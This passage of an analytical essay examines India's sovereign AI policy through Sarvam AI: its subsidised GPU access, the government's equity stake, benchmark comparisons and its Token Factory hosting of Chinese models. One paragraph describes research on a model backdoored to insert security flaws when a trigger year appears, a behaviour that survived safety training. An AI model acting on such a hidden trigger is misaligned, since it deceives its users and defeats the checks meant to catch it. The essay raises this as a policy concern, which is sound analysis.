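Outlook Business quotes Raghavan as saying Sarvam wants to show that "we can build world-class models from India", and the founders emphasize that they trained Sarvam-105B from scratch. They present Sarvam as more than a model maker. Republic World's *India Must Develop Sovereign AI to Avoid 'Digital Colony' Risk* describes their "full-stack" approach, which combines models with applications and the computing to run them.

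In June, Kumar said the company's voice products handled millions of interactions a day and that use of its hosted models had tripled in three months. He planned to operate tens of megawatts of AI computing in India by 2027 and to sell inference to banks, governments and startups. Raghavan says Indian languages, voice, low data costs and design for scale determine how widely Indians will adopt AI. Nilekani could agree with all four, and only Indian languages has much to do with who trained the LLM.

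That makes Sarvam an odd champion for one side of this debate, since it also earns money from the kind of work the other side recommends. The mixture makes commercial sense because Sarvam could still sell voice agents and computing if models became commodities. The company could also survive if it gave up training large models. Another Indian startup, Krutrim, founded by Bhavish Aggarwal of the ride-hailing company Ola, has moved from building foundation models to selling cloud services.

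The founders are frank about relying on imported chips. Raghavan told Business Today that this might change in perhaps five years, and that India also lags in running imported systems efficiently at scale. The dependence extends beyond processors, as NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* lists NVIDIA networking equipment and datasets among the things Sarvam used. The datasets are another reason to doubt Kumar's claim that Sarvam built everything with "no data dependency".

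A writer in ThePrint argues that a country is only as independent as the link in its supply chain that is hardest to replace. This is a fair criticism of the word "sovereign", but losing some links would have an effect sooner than losing others. If the United States stopped selling GPUs to India, the ones already in Indian data centres would keep running while India looked for other suppliers, whereas Fable 5's users lost access to it the same day.

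### Choosing what to own

The same writer distinguishes running AI from building it, arguing that running models domestically on imported chips is much more achievable than training frontier models and may matter more for a country's daily needs. Vembu proposes something similar, with some Indian research added. The government seems to have been thinking along these lines too. Rakshit Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that after the June order, it began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure to limit the effect of future restrictions.

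Another compromise is to require Indian models only where the stakes are highest. A shop could use whichever foreign service is cheapest. The farm helpline could run an open-weight model in India, with a second ready in case the first falls behind. The armed forces, and perhaps the systems that settle payments between banks, would use models Indians had trained from scratch.

A good reason to treat those last cases differently is that someone who downloads a model can't be sure what its developer trained it to do. Hosting would deal with the risk of a cut-off, but not with this one. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A hostile developer could do something similar. Training from scratch in India reduces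 that risk, but less if the data comes from abroad or a foreign model generates some of it.

This approach would cost far less than Pai wants to spend and would still give Indian engineers large models to practise on. It would also create a protected market, giving every Indian model company a reason to argue that its customers were in a sensitive sector. Hospitals, tax offices and power companies could all be classed as sensitive. If the Indian models were worse than the alternatives, the country's most important institutions would be using the worse models. The military might accept a weaker model in return for knowing who trained it, but a hospital probably shouldn't.

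## Should public money pay for Sarvam's computing?

Sarvam's government support comes as a discount on rented GPUs. The IndiaAI Mission pays part of the rental bill to the companies that supply the GPUs, not to Sarvam.

### How the discount works

Fourteen companies won bids to supply the Mission's GPUs, with chips from makers including Nvidia, Intel and AMD, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Nvidia names Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, as the cloud partner on Sarvam's project. An approved startup rents GPUs by the hour at a reduced price, and the government pays the rest. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) puts the reduced price at under ₹100 an hour, compared with more than ₹200 elsewhere. The bureau's earlier figure, used in the helpline example, was ₹65.

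Accounts of the government's share differ. Kumar says about 20 startups got a 40% discount. The Press Information Bureau says startups building Indian models get up to 25% of their computing costs covered through "a mix of grants and equity", but doesn't give the split.

A rough calculation suggests that the subsidy covered closer to 40% of the full price of Sarvam's computing than 25%. Running the company's 4,096 H100s continuously for six months would take about 18 million GPU-hours. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) puts the subsidy at ₹98.68 crore (about $11 million), or about ₹55 for each of those hours. If ₹55 was 40% of the full price, Sarvam paid the other ₹82, which fits the official figure of "under ₹100". If it was 25%, Sarvam paid about ₹164, which is well above that figure.

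Sarvam probably paid around ₹148 crore ($16 million) itself. That was a lot for a company that had raised little more than $50 million by the time it launched the models, and the discount may well have determined how large a model it could attempt. The discount was a small expense for the government, at about 1% of the Mission's budget.

Eighteen million GPU-hours is surprisingly high, though. DeepSeek's estimate of $5.6 million for V3, at $2 an hour, implies 2.8 million hours for a model several times the size of Sarvam-105B. DeepSeek left out its earlier experiments, whereas Sarvam's total would include experiments, failed runs and a second LLM. Even so, the gap suggests that Sarvam had fewer GPUs for part of the time or that many of them sat idle. The ministry could settle this by publishing the hours Sarvam used.

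### The government's stake

The government also expects a small share of Sarvam in return for the cheap computing. The company issued it compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must turn into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, citing The Economic Times, reported in June 2026 that these would probably become a 1–2% stake during Sarvam's funding round.

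At the round's valuation of $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. This is more than the whole subsidy, so taxpayers could make a profit on paper. But $11 million would buy only about 0.7% of the company at that valuation, so either the debentures convert at a lower price or the government has given Sarvam more support than the published figure. The government also can't easily sell shares in a private company, and the stake could become worthless if Sarvam fails.

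### Twenty-three downloads

The complaint that Sarvam has little to show for the support it has received goes back to May 2025. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, an American firm that has invested in Anthropic, pointed out that Sarvam-M had only 23 downloads in the two days after its release. He compared this with Dia, an open model made by two Korean students that turns text into expressive speech, which had about 200,000 downloads in a month. Das called the comparison "embarrassing" and wrote that "nobody is really demanding a marginally improved 24B Indic language model", according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model*.

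Two days is too short to judge a model, and Dia is a toy that anyone can enjoy in a minute. The investor Pratyush Chaudhury defended Sarvam-M as a real technical achievement, given how few powerful GPUs India had and how little Indian-language text public datasets contain. But BharatGen's model, Param 1, had even fewer downloads than Sarvam-M, with 12, and the AI entrepreneur Amit Vyas suggested that Indians aspire to work in English. If he is right, every Indian-language model has a smaller market than its makers hope, though Raghavan's figure of 57% who prefer their own language is evidence against this.

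Sarvam-M probably used none of the subsidised computing. It was separate from the models Sarvam had promised the Mission, and Kumar says Sarvam used the discounted GPUs for the original 105-billion-parameter model. Das had a fair point about what people wanted, but his numbers are weak evidence about the subsidy.

### What the subsidised model can do

Artificial Analysis tested Sarvam-105B in April 2026 on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from a range of tests. The model scored 18, up from 8 for Sarvam-M. Open-weight models of similar size did better:

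| Model | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 23 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 |
| Sarvam-105B | 18 |

Sarvam-105B beat GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to complete a job in several steps. But on TerminalBench Hard, which tests difficult command-line tasks, it scored 1.5%, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. It also scored −60 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that deducts marks for wrong answers, because it often guessed when it should have declined to answer. This is a problem for the cotton helpline, because a farmer may spray a crop based on a guess.

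These results suggest that India could have downloaded a better general-purpose model for free. But the index is mostly in English, and the government picked Sarvam largely for its work in Indian languages. Sarvam AI's documentation page for Sarvam-105B reports that the model won 90% of head-to-head comparisons in those languages.

The November upgrade, Sarvam-105B-1711, did much better in Sarvam's own tests. Its average over eight conversational-agent benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and its Indian-language score rose from 30.1 to 79.1, according to 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*, a Taiwanese news report. The earlier model's 30.1 is odd, since it was supposedly winning 90% of its comparisons, and it shows how much results depend on the choice of test. On the eight benchmarks, the upgrade is level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna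 (66.3), according to figures Kanchwala takes from a post on X. Sarvam itself puts the model in the "Flash-Lite" class of small, cheap models, so it has caught up with Google's budget models but not its best ones.

It is also cheap. Sarvam charges ₹10 per million tokens of input and ₹25 per million of output, which averages ₹13.75 (about $0.15) per million for a customer who sends three tokens for each one received. Kanchwala puts Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at $0.85. A million helpline calls of 2,000 tokens each would cost about ₹27,500 with Sarvam and ₹150,000 with Google, both far less than Nilekani's one rupee a call. But Sarvam's prices are introductory and run until the end of 2026.

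According to Faisal, Sarvam's subsidised access ended in March 2026. If so, the public helped pay for the February model, and private money probably paid for most of the improvement since. The subsidy still deserves some credit for that improvement, because Sarvam would have had nothing to improve without the February model.

### Is the government paying for the wrong thing?

Some critics would object to the subsidy even if Sarvam's models were excellent. The Wadhwani Foundation, a non-profit that works on jobs and entrepreneurship, holds that the government should not focus on training models from scratch, and the Economic Survey takes a similar position. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has argued that India neglects talent, data and research.

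Sarvam's subsidy is too small to have crowded out much of this. The ₹98.68 crore could have done some good if the government had spent it on research grants or on recording rare languages, but it was only about 1% of the Mission's budget. The objection is stronger against the whole programme. If all 20 or so startups had received as much as Sarvam, the total would have been nearly ₹2,000 crore, or almost a fifth of the budget. Most probably got less, since few were planning models as large.

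Carnegie's three items also overlap with what Sarvam did. Its engineers learned to train large models, and it has released the weights, along with training recipes for the November version. A university could use these in its research. Still, a company decides what to publish and whom to hire, so subsidizing Sarvam is an indirect way to pay for public research. The government could get more for its money by requiring Sarvam to publish its data and failed experiments too in return for the discount.

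In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that a company with public support should answer for what it was expected to build, but they are more worried about the lack of an industry around it. They think India should judge its AI policy by the depth of its AI industry, including companies that run models and build applications, rather than by how many companies it selects or how many GPUs it hands out.

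The Mission's defenders can reply that it chose twelve model builders, not just one, and gave fourteen suppliers a reason to buy GPUs. But Business Standard reported in October that those suppliers would probably also offer capacity to global firms. That may be good business, or it may mean that too few Indian companies want to rent the capacity, as one would expect if Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan are right. Cheap GPUs help a company make a model but not find customers. The government could add to demand by buying more Indian AI services itself, if they are good enough.

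### Token Factory

Sarvam found customers by selling other companies' models. Its Token Factory service opened on 16 November 2026, according to Faisal, within a day of Raghavan's "digital colony" speech. It offers eight models, six of them Chinese, and runs them all on GPUs in India.

Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists eight models: two from DeepSeek, two GLM models from Z.ai, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Google's Gemma 4 31B, Sarvam-105B and one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers reach all of them through one interface that works like OpenAI's, so a team that already uses OpenAI can switch by changing the address and the model's name in its software.

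Much of Sarvam's own work goes into running the models cheaply. A model has to process the whole prompt before it answers, and many prompts begin with the same text. The farm helpline, for example, would send the same page of instructions with every call. Token Factory stores the processed version of this repeated text and reuses it. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017*, Sarvam's documentation page for one of the Chinese models, lists a price of ₹0.25 per million tokens for reused input and ₹14 for new input.

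The service angered founders and commentators online, who argued that a company the government had chosen to build an Indian model should be doing frontier research, not hosting foreign models. Kumar told Bloomberg, "We haven't changed our motto", and said that Sarvam would keep building models for India. He said that training models takes a lot of capital and that selling tokens brings in revenue, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026).

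Sarvam already had a good deal of this business. The company said it was serving more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone. At list prices, and assuming three tokens of new input for each token of output, that would bring in about ₹1.1 crore a day. Actual revenue is probably much lower, because much of the input is likely to be reused text. Kumar estimated that India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them, so Sarvam may already supply a noticeable share of the total.

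### Did Sarvam break any rules?

Some suspected that Sarvam had rented GPUs at public expense and was now using them to sell Chinese models. Kumar denied this on X, writing that the service runs on GPUs Sarvam obtained privately, "without any government support". Raghavan told Bloomberg the same. If the subsidised access did end in March, Sarvam had no discounted GPUs to use for this purpose by November.

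On 25 November, S. Krishnan of the IT ministry told reporters that "we do not see any misuse" of the Mission's support. He said the government had supported Sarvam to build models and that AI companies also need a way to earn revenue (Webindia123, *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row*, 2026).

Krishnan is probably right, but he was relying partly on "what Sarvam has told us", which is weaker evidence than an audit. His ministry also chose Sarvam, and the government expects to own part of it, so any other finding would embarrass the government. The suppliers' records of who used which GPUs, and when, would be more convincing.

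The subsidy did help Token Factory indirectly. Its catalogue includes Sarvam-105B, and the discount left Sarvam with more private money for other things. But every subsidy frees up money like this, and the Mission wanted its startups to become real businesses. Anyone else can also download Sarvam-105B and sell access to it.

### Does selling Chinese models fit Sarvam's case for sovereign AI?

A company can follow a subsidy's rules and still weaken the case for receiving it. Token Factory fits Kumar's own definition of sovereign AI, as does any open-weight model hosted in India. Raghavan says it also lets Indians pay for tokens without giving up their data. Krishnan similarly said that government departments use open-weight models so that "the data does not leak out of the country".

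These arguments support hosting models in India, and even Vembu, who didn't want the country to pursue frontier models, could have made them. Token Factory addresses much of Raghavan's complaint about exporting data, but India still relies on imported models.

Sarvam charges ₹55 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, and ₹25 for its own. DeepSeek's model accepts images and can take in about a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for Sarvam's. Customers are evidently willing to pay more than twice as much for the Chinese model, so critics can fairly ask why taxpayers should help train an Indian alternative.

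The best reply is that hosting models could pay for training new ones. Raghavan has said that India lags in running AI systems efficiently at scale, and Sarvam is now getting a lot of practice at this. If the Chinese developers stopped releasing their weights, Sarvam would have customers, engineers and income to train a replacement, whereas a company that only hosted models would lack the experience. But this depends on Sarvam spending the income on training. Krutrim's move from models to cloud services shows how easily a company can limit itself to the more profitable work.

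It also makes further subsidy harder to justify. Krishnan said the government is "continuing to support" Sarvam as it works towards its trillion-parameter model, though he didn't describe the terms. In 2025, Sarvam was a small company that might not have managed a large training run without help. It has since announced $309 million in new investment and has a growing business selling tokens. If investors will pay for the larger model, public money would do more good on work they have little reason to fund, such as models for Indian languages outside the ten that Sarvam covers.
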